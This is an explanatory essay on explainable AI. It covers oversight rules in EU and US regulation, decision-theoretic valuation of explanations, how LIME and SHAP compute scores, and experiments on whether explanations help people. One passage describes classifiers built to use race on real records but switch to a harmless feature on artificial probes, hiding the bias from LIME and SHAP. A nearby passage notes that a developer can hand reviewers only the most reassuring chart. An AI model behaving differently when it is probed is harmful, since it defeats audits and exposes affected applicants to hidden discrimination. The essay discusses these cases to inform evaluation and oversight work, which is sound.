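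The agencies say the revision reflects fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback. That experience is relevant because examiners see many models fail, but the guidance includes no comparison of approvals made with and without interpretability measures. It mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following it. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, so for now banks must decide for themselves how to review some of the models that are hardest to understand. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information on those systems.

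None of this gives a rejected borrower an explanation. A separate US law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the main reasons for refusing credit, or to tell applicants they can ask for them. A bank may therefore use one kind of explanation to validate its model and a different kind in its letters to applicants.

The Omnibus also allows the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, to order companies it supervises to explain their AI systems and provide access to them during an investigation. Investigators can check what a company tells them by inspecting the system, and companies that supply misleading information can be fined.

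The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops technical standards, has published voluntary guidance that covers all three purposes. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, proposes that a system should:

1. give evidence or reasons for its outputs;
2. make them understandable to the people they are for;
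3. ensure that they correctly reflect how it produced the output;
4. operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

By these standards, Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting was easy to understand but apparently incorrect. Phillips and colleagues also reviewed research on people's explanations of their own decisions and found them largely unreliable. This is a good reason not to hold machines to a standard that human experts don't meet, but it also suggests that a human overseer's stated reasons for overriding a model deserve some suspicion.

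NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) comes closest to addressing the decision to deploy. It says organisations should determine whether a system achieves its purpose and whether its development or deployment should proceed. It also says they should explain, validate and document the model, and it claims that explainable systems are easier to debug, monitor and audit. It cites the four principles and David Broniatowski's 2021 NIST report on the psychology of explanation, which draws on experiments showing that people tend to decide from the gist of information rather than its details. Those experiments can guide the design of explanations, but they do not test whether reviewers who have explanations approve better models.

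The framework adds to the confusion over terms by linking explainability to how a system reached a decision and interpretability to why. Paterakis and colleagues use the terms the other way round.

### Why each purpose needs its own evidence

The same explanation of the same model can work for one of these purposes and fail for another. For example, a lender's system might reject an applicant and report that two more years in her current job would have changed the result. This explanation helps her contest the decision, because she knows she has worked there for six years and can see that the lender recorded the wrong starting date.

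The loan officer sees the same explanation but has no reason to doubt the date. Short employment is a sensible reason for caution, so the explanation may make the officer more confident in a wrong output. The committee that approved the model learns even less, because its members need to know how the model treats thousands of applicants and whether it depends on a pattern that will disappear in the next recession.

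If loan officers in an experiment followed bad advice despite explanations, we would learn little about whether applicants can find mistakes in their own records, or whether a committee with several weeks and a full set of curves can find a fault like the asthma rule. Likewise, the pneumonia models support the use of readable rules when choosing a model, but they are weak evidence for Article 14, since no doctor used those rules to decide whether to follow a model's advice about a patient.

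Each purpose also needs its own measure of success. For contesting decisions, researchers could count how many wrong decisions people get reversed and how many groundless objections they make. For oversight, they could compare the decisions a person makes using the system with those the system makes alone. For approval, they could give reviewers a mix of sound and faulty models and record which ones they release. Such tests are unusual. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that papers on explainable recommendation systems mostly test whether a system meets its specification and seldom test whether it works in use.

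Some failures affect all three purposes. If an explanation misrepresents the model, the applicant contests the wrong reason, the officer trusts the wrong output and the committee approves the wrong model. Some people also think that a person refused a loan or a job deserves reasons as a matter of respect, even if the reasons change nothing. Experiments can't refute that view. But the Court of Justice held that the main purpose of the GDPR right is to let people contest decisions effectively, and evidence can show whether the right achieves that.

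### Do oversight rules ask too much of people?

Ben Green challenged rules on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. Some prohibit decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement, which often means that officials must understand the algorithm and be able to override it.

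Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require. The research he reviews suggests that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. They follow some poor outputs, override some good ones, and can introduce their own biases when they override. He finds little evidence that explanations solve this problem, and some evidence that they make people more willing to accept an algorithm's mistakes. Later experiments on hiring and lending have tested human overseers directly.

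Green also thinks that such rules can do harm. A government agency can defend a doubtful algorithm by pointing to the official who checks its outputs. When something goes wrong, that official takes the blame, although the agency chose the algorithm and the supplier built it. Green would therefore make agencies show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public could then review and approve the case. His proposal shifts the burden from the official who decides whether to rely on an output to the agency that decides whether to deploy the algorithm.

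Regulators have a reasonable reply, which the text of Article 14 largely supports. The article treats oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after providers have met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. It mentions automation bias, so its drafters did not assume that people are naturally good overseers. It also gives overseers tasks besides judging individual outputs. A radiographer who is no better than a model at finding tumours may still notice that it has started to label blank images as healthy. Stopping the system at that point requires much less skill than deciding which of its ordinary diagnoses are wrong. Removing the human would also leave nobody to hear an affected person's objection.

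This reply is convincing for obvious malfunctions but less so for ordinary errors. Under Article 14, overseers are still expected to interpret outputs and override them in particular cases, and Green doubts that they can. The article's strictest rule applies only to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. It requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but two people looking at the same pair of photographs might make the same mistake. Lawmakers can also waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and in those areas a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty.

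Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system. Regulators could interpret this to mean that providers must test their oversight measures on realistic users, which would be close to Green's proposal. Laux and Ruschemeier recommend that the technical standards for the Act refer to the current state of research on automation bias. The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because those standards were late, so the people drafting them still have time to include such a test.

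## How much an explanation can add to a decision, and how to measure it

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose using decision theory to value an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. Researchers often judge explanations instead by their faithfulness, or by whether people say they understand them.

### The value of an explanation

Their account describes a decision in four parts. The state is the fact that matters and that the person doesn't know, such as whether a model has a hidden fault. The signal is what the person sees before deciding, which may include an explanation. The action is what they choose to do, such as releasing or withholding the model. The payoff is a number for how good each action is in each state. The value of an explanation is then the best expected payoff with it minus the best expected payoff without it:

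value of Z = E_z[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | z] ] − maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

Here Z is the explanation, z is what it shows in one case, a is the action, s is the state and u is the payoff. The first term is the expected payoff from the best action for each z, averaged according to how often each z occurs. The second term is the expected payoff from the best single action for someone who knows only how likely each state is. The value is never negative, because an ideal decision-maker can ignore an unhelpful explanation. It is zero if no z would change the best action.

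In an invented example, a reviewer must decide whether to release a model that has a hidden fault with probability 0.3. Releasing a sound model is worth 10, releasing a faulty one is worth −30, and withholding the model is worth 0. Without more evidence, the expected value of release is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so the reviewer should withhold the model.

Now suppose the reviewer gets an explanation that shows a warning sign, or flag, for 80% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones. Out of 100 such models, we would expect:

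| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 24 | 6 |
| Sound | 7 | 63 |

About 77% of flagged models are faulty, so the reviewer should withhold them. Only about 9% of unflagged models are faulty, and releasing those models gives an average payoff of 0.63 × 10 − 0.06 × 30 = 4.5 for each model reviewed. The best average payoff without the explanation was 0, so the explanation adds 4.5.

Only a reviewer who uses the explanation perfectly gets that much. A reviewer who also releases half of the flagged models gets 1.25. A reviewer who feels reassured by the explanation, whatever it shows, releases every model and gets −2, which is worse than having no explanation.

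An explanation's value also depends on what other evidence the reviewer has. If a second test already reveals the fault with certainty, the reviewer can release exactly the sound models and get 7, and the explanation adds nothing. An imperfect test can have nearly the same effect. If it catches 90% of faulty models and never fails a sound one, releasing every model that passes yields 6.1. If the explanation flags the remaining faulty models at its usual 80% rate, withholding flagged models as well raises the payoff only to 6.12, because the reviewer also withholds some sound models. If it flags every fault the test misses, the payoff is 6.3. An explanation that looks valuable by itself may therefore add very little to a good test, and it adds most when it catches faults the test misses.

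The explanation's value also depends on the loss from releasing a faulty model. If that loss is more than 105, the reviewer should withhold even the unflagged models, and if it is less than about 2.9, the reviewer should release everything. In either case, the explanation is worth nothing. When people disagree about the payoffs, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value for a wide range of them and looking at the worst case.

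To do any of these calculations, a reviewer needs to know how often the explanation flags faulty models and how often it flags sound ones. Developers could estimate both rates by trying the explanation on models whose faults they already know, for example because they planted the faults themselves.

### What people gain in practice

Guo and colleagues consider techniques that compute an explanation from a model's input and its prediction. They prove that such an explanation tells nothing new to someone who already has both and can use them perfectly. For example, a heatmap of a hotel review highlights words that the reader can already see. People may still benefit, because they overlook things and have limited time, and highlighting can make the relevant words easier to find. An explanation of this kind is therefore useful only if its users fall short of perfect use in a way that it can fix.

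The ideal person in this proof also knows how inputs and predictions relate to the truth in the setting that matters. The pneumonia team lacked this knowledge because their data could not show what happened to asthmatic patients who were sent home, so the proof doesn't imply that the readable rules were useless to them. The pneumonia case also suggests a limit on the method, which needs examples where the evaluator knows the true state. Such examples are hard to find when the available data have the same fault as the model.

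Guo and colleagues estimate several quantities. The theoretic value is the most that an ideal decision-maker could gain from all the information about a case, compared with knowing only how common each state is. It depends on the task and is the same for every explanation. They also estimate how much of this gain the explanation alone could provide, which is the quantity in the release example. The human-complementary value is the part of the possible gain that people's own decisions don't already capture. The behavioural value is how much better or worse people do when they receive the explanation.

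They used these quantities to reanalyse two earlier experiments. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews captured only about a fifth of the possible gain without help. A heatmap of influential words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8.

In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive, with help from an AI. Most of the explanations contained almost nothing useful that people's own judgements had missed. None of the four types of explanation changed average accuracy by more than 2 points, and one type reliably made people slightly less accurate on the beer reviews.

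Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the second result. They recommend first testing a few people without explanations to find out what information they miss, then choosing explanations that supply it. This advice is good and easy to follow, but there is little evidence that the method can predict results. Guo and colleagues already knew how both experiments had turned out. They had to recreate the hotel study's explanations because its dataset did not include the ones people had seen. They also had to group similar reviews together, since each review is unique and an ideal reader would otherwise appear to know every answer. Different groupings could give different estimates of how well an ideal reader could do.

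One group in the hotel experiment saw heatmaps that highlighted words at random, and their accuracy still rose by 7 points. The uncertainty ranges overlap (3 to 10 points for the random heatmaps and 7 to 13 for the real ones), so much of the benefit may not have come from seeing the model's reasons. Perhaps people read more carefully when some words are highlighted.

Neither experiment asked people whether to release a model. Guo and colleagues also tried their method on a simulated audit of a language model, which is closer to a deployment decision.

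### What a sound study needs

To measure the behavioural value of an explanation, researchers need a comparison group that gets everything except the explanation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people online whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food. People with no help were right 46% of the time, those who saw an AI's recommendation 68%, and those who also saw an explanation 74%. Without the group that saw only the recommendation, the whole 28-point difference could have been credited to the explanation.

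Of the 28-point gain, 22 points came from the recommendation and 6 from the explanations. Without the middle group, all 28 could have been credited to the explanations. The 6-point figure is uncertain because that group had only 19 people. Even with explanations, people did only about as well as they would have by copying the AI's answers, which were right about 75% of the time.

Comparing people who get explanations with people who get none doesn't show whether the content of the explanations matters, which is the problem the random heatmap raises. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) added a group that received empty explanations. Their participants practised chess puzzles with advice from a program. Some read that a move "is the most advantageous", which they already knew because the program had recommended it. Others read that the move "forks the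 king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then tried new puzzles, and each mistake reduced their bonus. Shymanski and colleagues report that most explanations increase satisfaction regardless of their quality. If so, users surveyed about their satisfaction will probably rate a system higher with explanations than without, even if the explanations are useless.

A study of release decisions also needs both good and bad models, because a worse reviewer can score higher when all the models are good. If every model in the earlier release example were good, the reviewer who is reassured and releases everything would average 10 per model. The careful reviewer would withhold the 10% that the explanation wrongly flags, and average 9.

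Studies of when people rely on an AI need to include wrong outputs for the same reason. Buçinca and colleagues compared an explanation that listed the ingredients the AI had recognised with one that showed four plates of food it considered similar. People did about equally well with either when the AI was right, scoring 81% with ingredients and 78% with similar plates, but when it was wrong they scored 48% with ingredients and 63% with similar plates. A test using only correct recommendations would have missed this difference.

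Researchers also need to score the decisions and tell participants how the scoring works. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call participants' decisions flawed only if the participants had enough information to work out the best choice. Participants need to know the possible states, how likely each one is, how the evidence relates to them, and how the researchers will score each action. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in AI-assisted decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment.

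In the release example, if the penalty for releasing a faulty model is 10 instead of 30, releasing has an expected payoff of 4 even without any evidence. A participant who doesn't know the penalty might reasonably assume it is about 10 and release most models. Researchers who had a penalty of 30 in mind would record this as over-reliance, even though the participant was assuming a different penalty.

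Hullman and colleagues also want researchers to compare each decision with the best choice given what was known at the time, not with how things turned out. About 9% of the unflagged models in the example are faulty, but a reviewer who releases one of them has not made a mistake, because releasing an unflagged model was still the best choice.

Stating the payoffs makes a study less realistic. A hospital committee has to work out for itself what is at stake, including how much harm a faulty model would do. An experiment that supplies the payoffs can show whether reviewers use the evidence well, but not how well they judge the stakes.

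### Realistic tasks and cheaper substitutes

Realistic users and stakes are the most expensive requirement to meet. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divide evaluations into three levels by how closely they resemble real use. In the most realistic, application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task or a shortened version of it. For a credit model, a bank's own validators might review a mix of sound and faulty models with their usual documents and time. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that researchers should check how much explanations written by people help with the same task, since a computed explanation may be better than none but still less useful than a colleague's note.

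Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, often with members of the public. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict a model's output, or name a change to the input that would alter the output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal measure, such as the number of branches in a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most suitable when earlier experiments with people have validated the type of model. It may also be appropriate when a method is immature or when testing it on people would be unethical.

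We can use the simpler levels of evaluation to learn about real decisions only if their results carry over, which Doshi-Velez and Kim treat as an open problem. Buçinca and colleagues tested this with a second experiment on the same plates of food, in which they told 183 people the true fat content and asked them to predict the AI's answer. Accuracy was 64% with both kinds of explanation, but 62% of participants preferred the kind that showed similar plates.

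In the experiment where people made their own decisions, the preference reversed. Of those who saw explanations, 63% preferred the lists of ingredients and 65% trusted them more, although they corrected more of the AI's errors with the similar plates. The prediction task had not revealed that difference in accuracy. Trust was an even worse guide, since people placed more of it in the explanation that left them more likely to follow a wrong recommendation.

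Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks differ because people have to study an AI's explanation to predict its answer, but can skim or ignore it when making their own decisions. In a follow-up, they asked 11 people to think aloud while making the decisions, and 8 preferred the similar plates, as in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention, which would fit the theory, but the group was small and mostly graduate students.

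The researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results. Still, one pair of tasks can't show that substitutes always mislead. In the prediction task, participants happened to prefer the explanation that was better at exposing errors, so a designer who followed their preferences would have made the right choice. The decision task also differed a lot from decisions in a hospital or a bank, because the AI was simulated and each participant earned $5 for about ten minutes' work.

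### How researchers test explanations now

In CSET's review of explainable recommendation systems, Narayanan, Schoeberl and Rudner (2025) distinguish tests of correctness, which check whether a system meets its specification, from tests of effectiveness, which check whether it works in use. In the release example, a test of correctness would check whether the explanation flags 80% of faulty models, and a test of effectiveness would check whether reviewers who see the flags release fewer faulty models.

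Researchers need to test both correctness and effectiveness, because flags that appear at random won't help anyone. CSET's review found five kinds of evaluation: case studies, comparisons between systems, parameter tuning, surveys and operational tests. It covers only one type of system, so the preference for testing correctness may not hold elsewhere. CSET studied published research partly because developers don't always disclose how they evaluate their products, so companies may run tests of effectiveness that outsiders never see.

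Suh and colleagues estimate that 0.7% of explainability papers include human tests, and point out that even if the true share were ten times that, it would be only 7%. They also read the 237 relevant papers whose titles or abstracts used terms such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback", and 109 of these reported no experiment with people. Some claimed that their method was explainable by design and needed no such test. Others compared their method's output with labels people had provided earlier, which doesn't show whether anyone understands the explanation.

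Many of the 128 papers that did test with people would fail the requirements above, so they cannot show whether an explanation improves a decision. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and many recruited students to assess tools meant for doctors, pilots or security specialists. Researchers often only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare its output with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors.

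Suh and colleagues accept that some work doesn't need such tests, for example when researchers use explanations to make a scientific discovery that specialists can check directly. A more common excuse is that the tests take too much time and effort, and experiments with professionals are certainly hard to arrange. The fraud analysts in a study that AIhub describes had to take time away from their daily work. Suh and colleagues reply that researchers rely on datasets to measure accuracy even though these also take a long time to collect and contain human biases.

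## Whether explanations are accurate and whether people read them correctly

A list of feature scores can mislead a reviewer because the scores describe the model inaccurately, or because the reviewer draws the wrong conclusion from correct scores. Researchers can look for the first problem by computing explanations for models they control, but finding the second takes experiments with people. LIME and SHAP are a good place to start, because the explanations people see at work are mostly of this kind and the finished charts don't show several of the choices made in producing them.

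### How LIME computes its scores

LIME needs only the ability to send inputs to a model and record what comes out. To explain why a classifier rated a film review as positive, it goes through five steps:

1. Describe the review in terms a person can follow, as a list of words that are present or absent. For a photograph, the units are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many altered copies by deleting random words, or greying out random patches.
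3. Run the classifier on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a simple formula to the weighted results, with a coefficient for only a handful of words. These coefficients are the scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the general aim as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where x is the input, f the model, G a family of simple models and g one member of it. L measures how badly g matches f near x, and Ω grows with the complexity of g. LIME looks for the g with the smallest total. For scored words, the mismatch is

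L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is an altered copy, z′ records which words it still contains, D is its distance from the original, and σ sets how quickly the weights shrink with distance. Ω caps the number of words at K. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with an approximate method, the lasso, and then fits their coefficients.

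Suppose a review consists of the words "not bad", and the classifier puts the probability that it is positive at 0.9. For "not" alone it gives 0.4, for "bad" alone 0.1, and for an empty review 0.5. If all four versions count equally, the best-fitting formula is

0.275 + 0.35 × (not) + 0.05 × (bad)

where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is missing. "Bad" gets a small positive score, as if it were a mild compliment. The classifier responds to the combination of the two words, and a formula that adds up separate scores can't express that. It misses each of the four outputs by 0.225.

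Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model's behaviour is far from linear even close to the input, there may be no linear formula that explains it faithfully. The units of the explanation can also be unsuitable. Image patches, for example, cannot show why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the colour is spread over the whole picture. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula matches the model on the altered copies and giving the user that figure. This is sensible because the chart alone does not show how good the match is.

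The scores also depend on σ. A small σ makes the formula describe a tiny neighbourhood of the review, while a large one gives weight to copies that have lost most of their words. Two analysts using different settings can therefore get different scores for the same output, and so can one analyst who runs LIME twice, because the random deletions differ.

### What a Shapley value says

SHAP divides a model's output among its features using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Shapley was working out how to share a team's winnings fairly when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. SHAP treats the features as the players and the output as the winnings.

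Suppose a lender's model predicts the risk that an applicant will default. With no information about the applicant, it gives a baseline of 0.2. Knowing only feature A, a missed payment, raises the prediction to 0.5. Knowing only feature B, a recent change of job, raises it to 0.3. Knowing both raises it to 0.9. How much A adds depends on the order:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.3 | 0.4 |
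| B first, then A | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The two values add up to 0.7, which is exactly the gap between the baseline and the prediction. For n features, the rule is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where N is the full set of features, S is a group of features that doesn't include i, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Twenty features already give over a million groups, so SHAP software usually works from a sample of groups or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

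Most models need a value for every feature, so to compute v(S) the software has to fill in the features it is treating as unknown. Filling them in from other people's records can create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment. Using values typical of similar people avoids this, but a feature the model ignores can then receive credit because it is correlated with one the model uses. Two programs that fill in the values differently can therefore report different "Shapley values" for the same model and applicant.

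A reader can conclude from 0.45 and 0.25 that this rule, with this baseline, attributes nearly twice as much of the rise to the missed payment as to the change of job. Without the missed payment, the risk would fall by 0.6, to 0.3, so it would be wrong to read 0.45 as the size of that fall.

A second model predicts a risk of 0.65 from A alone, 0.45 from B alone, and 0.9 from both. The Shapley values are again 0.45 and 0.25. If the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 0.4, clearing up the missed payment would get the applicant a loan under the first model but not under the second, even though the two charts are identical. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs a counterfactual explanation. The values also don't show that missing a payment causes people to default, or that it would matter as much for another applicant.

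### Testing the scores against the model

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test of accuracy in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map that shows what an image classifier has learned should change when that learning is erased. They replaced the trained weights in several networks with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorize individual examples.

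Some well-known techniques, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps after randomisation. Others, including plain gradients and Grad-CAM, produced maps that changed as they should. The maps that barely changed were persuasive because they traced the outline of the object. A reviewer who saw a neat outline of a bird would naturally think the classifier had relied on the bird, but an edge detector, which has no access to the classifier, draws similar outlines.

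Passing this test is only weak evidence that a map is accurate, since a map of pure noise would change too. Alexander Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that uninformative maps can score very well on tests of this type. Randomisation is therefore useful for rejecting techniques but much less useful for ranking the ones that pass.

Other tests delete the features with the highest scores and check whether the model's output falls. The tester has to replace the deleted pixels with something, such as a black square, a grey square or a blur. All of these are unlike the photographs the model learned from, so it may react to the patch itself. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examines how the choice of replacement affects measures of explanation quality.

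Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared the techniques in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They first interviewed 25 data scientists about what they count as disagreement between explanations, such as different top features, or the same features with opposite signs. Then they applied six techniques, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to the same predictions on tabular, text and image data. The techniques often disagreed, and practitioners who saw conflicting explanations tended to choose between them by rules of thumb.

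Disagreement between explanations is a serious problem for approving models. A developer who wants approval can compute six charts and hand over the most reassuring one, and the reviewer will not know that the other five exist. The disagreement doesn't prove that any of the explanations is wrong, because LIME and SHAP measure different things.

A dishonest developer can design a model to produce misleading explanations. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that relied on race when judging real people but switched to a harmless feature whenever the input looked artificial. LIME and SHAP explain a model largely by testing it on artificial inputs, so their explanations could hide the role of race. Testing the classifiers on real records would have shown that they relied on it.

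The most general result comes from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), by Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues. It proves that inferring a model's behavior from feature scores alone, for example whether its output would rise if a feature rose slightly, can be no better than random guessing. The result holds for reasonably flexible families of models, which include most neural networks, and for techniques with two properties. The scores must add up to the gap between the model's output and a baseline, and if one model is the sum of two others, its scores must be the sums of theirs. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a popular technique for neural networks.

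A model with a single feature shows why. Suppose it predicts the risk of default from income alone, its baseline is 0.2, and it gives an applicant 0.5. The scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, so income gets 0.3. It would get the same score whether a little more income would make the risk fall steeply, rise, or stay flat.

These theorems concern what the scores can guarantee. They don't show that real readers usually guess wrong, and a reader who already knows that risk always falls with income can infer much more from the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues advise stating the question precisely and then testing it directly on the model. A reviewer who wants to know what slightly more income would do can change the income and run the model again. This also takes less computation than Shapley values, which makes it a strong alternative to any attribution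 technique.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin argues for using models that don't need post-hoc explanations, mainly on the grounds that any such explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box on every input, it would be an equivalent model that people could read, and developers could use it instead. An explanation that matches the black box 90% of the time is wrong about one output in ten, and the user can't tell which. Even where the outputs match, the explanation may use different features from the black box.

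The argument's practical force depends on readable models being nearly as accurate as opaque ones. Rudin thinks they usually are when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as ages, test results and past payments. Her best-known example is a comparison with COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. Her group's method found a short list of rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS. The rules predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three.

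She suggests this is because many datasets allow a huge number of models with nearly the same accuracy, and some of those are likely to be simple. The pneumonia data fit this account, since the readable model slightly outperformed a random forest.

Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well. She also proposes a milder rule that anyone who introduces a black box must report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The milder rule is hard to argue with, because reviewers would learn how much accuracy a hospital or court gives up by choosing an interpretable model, which they rarely know now.

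One objection is that her claim about accuracy applies to tables of data but not to photographs, speech or open-ended text. Large language models, for example, have no readable alternative yet. Researchers have built networks that classify an input by comparing it with learned examples, or prototypes, but a reader may not see why the network considers two cases similar. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes such a network matching a review of one film to a review of a quite different film without marking any word as important.

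Critics can also accept that every post-hoc explanation is wrong somewhere but can still be useful. LIME's approximation was good enough to reveal that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", which a developer could confirm by deleting the word. An approximate explanation is much more dangerous when the reader treats it as the final answer.

A third objection is that people may misread a model even when they can see all of its workings. Experiments have tested this, and the results don't fully support either side.

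### What people take from a readable model

Researchers usually test whether people understand a model by asking them to predict its output. In forward simulation, a participant sees a new input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input, its output and perhaps an explanation, and then predicts the output for an altered version of that input. For example, a loan officer might learn why a model rejected an applicant and then predict whether it would still reject her if her income were higher.

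*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It used either eight features or just two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. The predictions were the same in every group for almost all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

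In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. Those with a model first guessed its prediction, then saw it, then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two weights guessed the model's predictions most accurately. People who saw all eight weights guessed least accurately, worse than people with a black-box model, though the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

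Understanding the two-feature model did not lead to better use of it. On ordinary apartments, people who saw its weights followed it no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box. They reported a quarter of a point more confidence in it on a five-point scale, but this difference did not reappear in a second experiment with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels. In both experiments, having any model made people more accurate on ordinary apartments, but they would have been even more accurate if they had copied its predictions.

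The model could make large errors because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the two surplus bathrooms inflated the prediction by $700,000. More surprisingly, people who saw the model's weights corrected this price less than people who did not, in both experiments, even though seeing the weights should have helped them notice the error. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without any model gave the most accurate prices, and people with a clear model did worse than people with a black box.

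Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for the clear models' disadvantage. The extra numbers might have distracted people from the odd layout, or people who could predict the inflated price might have written it down as their guess and then stayed close to it. In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw any model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, nobody had to guess the model's prediction, so the second explanation could not apply, but the disadvantage came back. It disappeared again among people who saw a message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Distraction therefore seems to be at least part of the cause.

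The participants were members of the public who were paid a small fee to price apartments, and the result rests on a few very unusual apartments. An estate agent would probably have noticed that a one-bedroom apartment had three bathrooms, with or without seeing the model's weights. Still, a readable model made its users less alert to its mistakes in three experiments, which is evidence against the expectation that readability helps people notice them.

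The researchers found the weights useful because they could see that the model would overvalue bathrooms, which told them which apartment to invent. They add that such cases would have been harder to find with a black box. The same weights helped experts looking for faults in the model as a whole but hindered people pricing individual apartments. This fits Rudin's argument rather well for deployment decisions but poorly for reliance decisions.

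### Which post-hoc explanations help people predict a model

A forward simulation test can be too easy. If the model is usually right, people can score well by giving the right answer themselves. If they see an explanation of the case they are predicting, they may be able to read the model's output from it. To prevent both problems, Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs, and in the forward test they explained one set of cases and tested people on another. Each participant also predicted the model's outputs for the same cases before and after seeing explanations.

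The participants were students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and they gave 2,166 responses. They predicted the outputs of small neural networks that either classified film reviews or estimated from personal records whether someone earned over $50,000. The experiment tested LIME, prototypes and two other techniques. One gives a short rule that nearly guarantees the output for similar inputs, and the other shows a series of edits to the input that changes the output. A fifth group saw a combination of all four.

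Before seeing explanations, the students predicted correctly about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on income records. LIME raised their accuracy by 11 percentage points on income records (uncertainty range about 2 to 20) but by only 1 point on reviews. Prototypes raised accuracy on counterfactual predictions by about 10 points (range 1 to 18). Neither the other techniques nor the combination had a clear effect. Hase and Bansal reported twenty such estimates, so about one would look significant by chance even if nothing worked. But the ranges are so wide that the experiment could easily have missed real benefits.

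One of their failures shows how an inaccurate explanation can mislead even a careful reader. The network had rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the network rated it negative. LIME had given every word a weight below 0.04 and put nearly all of the positive score in the formula's constant term. Anyone who read that correctly would have predicted no change. Only 7 of 13 responses were right.

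The students also rated how well each explanation showed the network's reasons. LIME and the combination got the highest ratings, but a high rating did not predict that the student would get the next answer right. Asking users which explanation they find clearest is therefore a poor way to choose one.

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a neural network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar examples with the network's results, and half the participants also saw saliency maps for those examples. People with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

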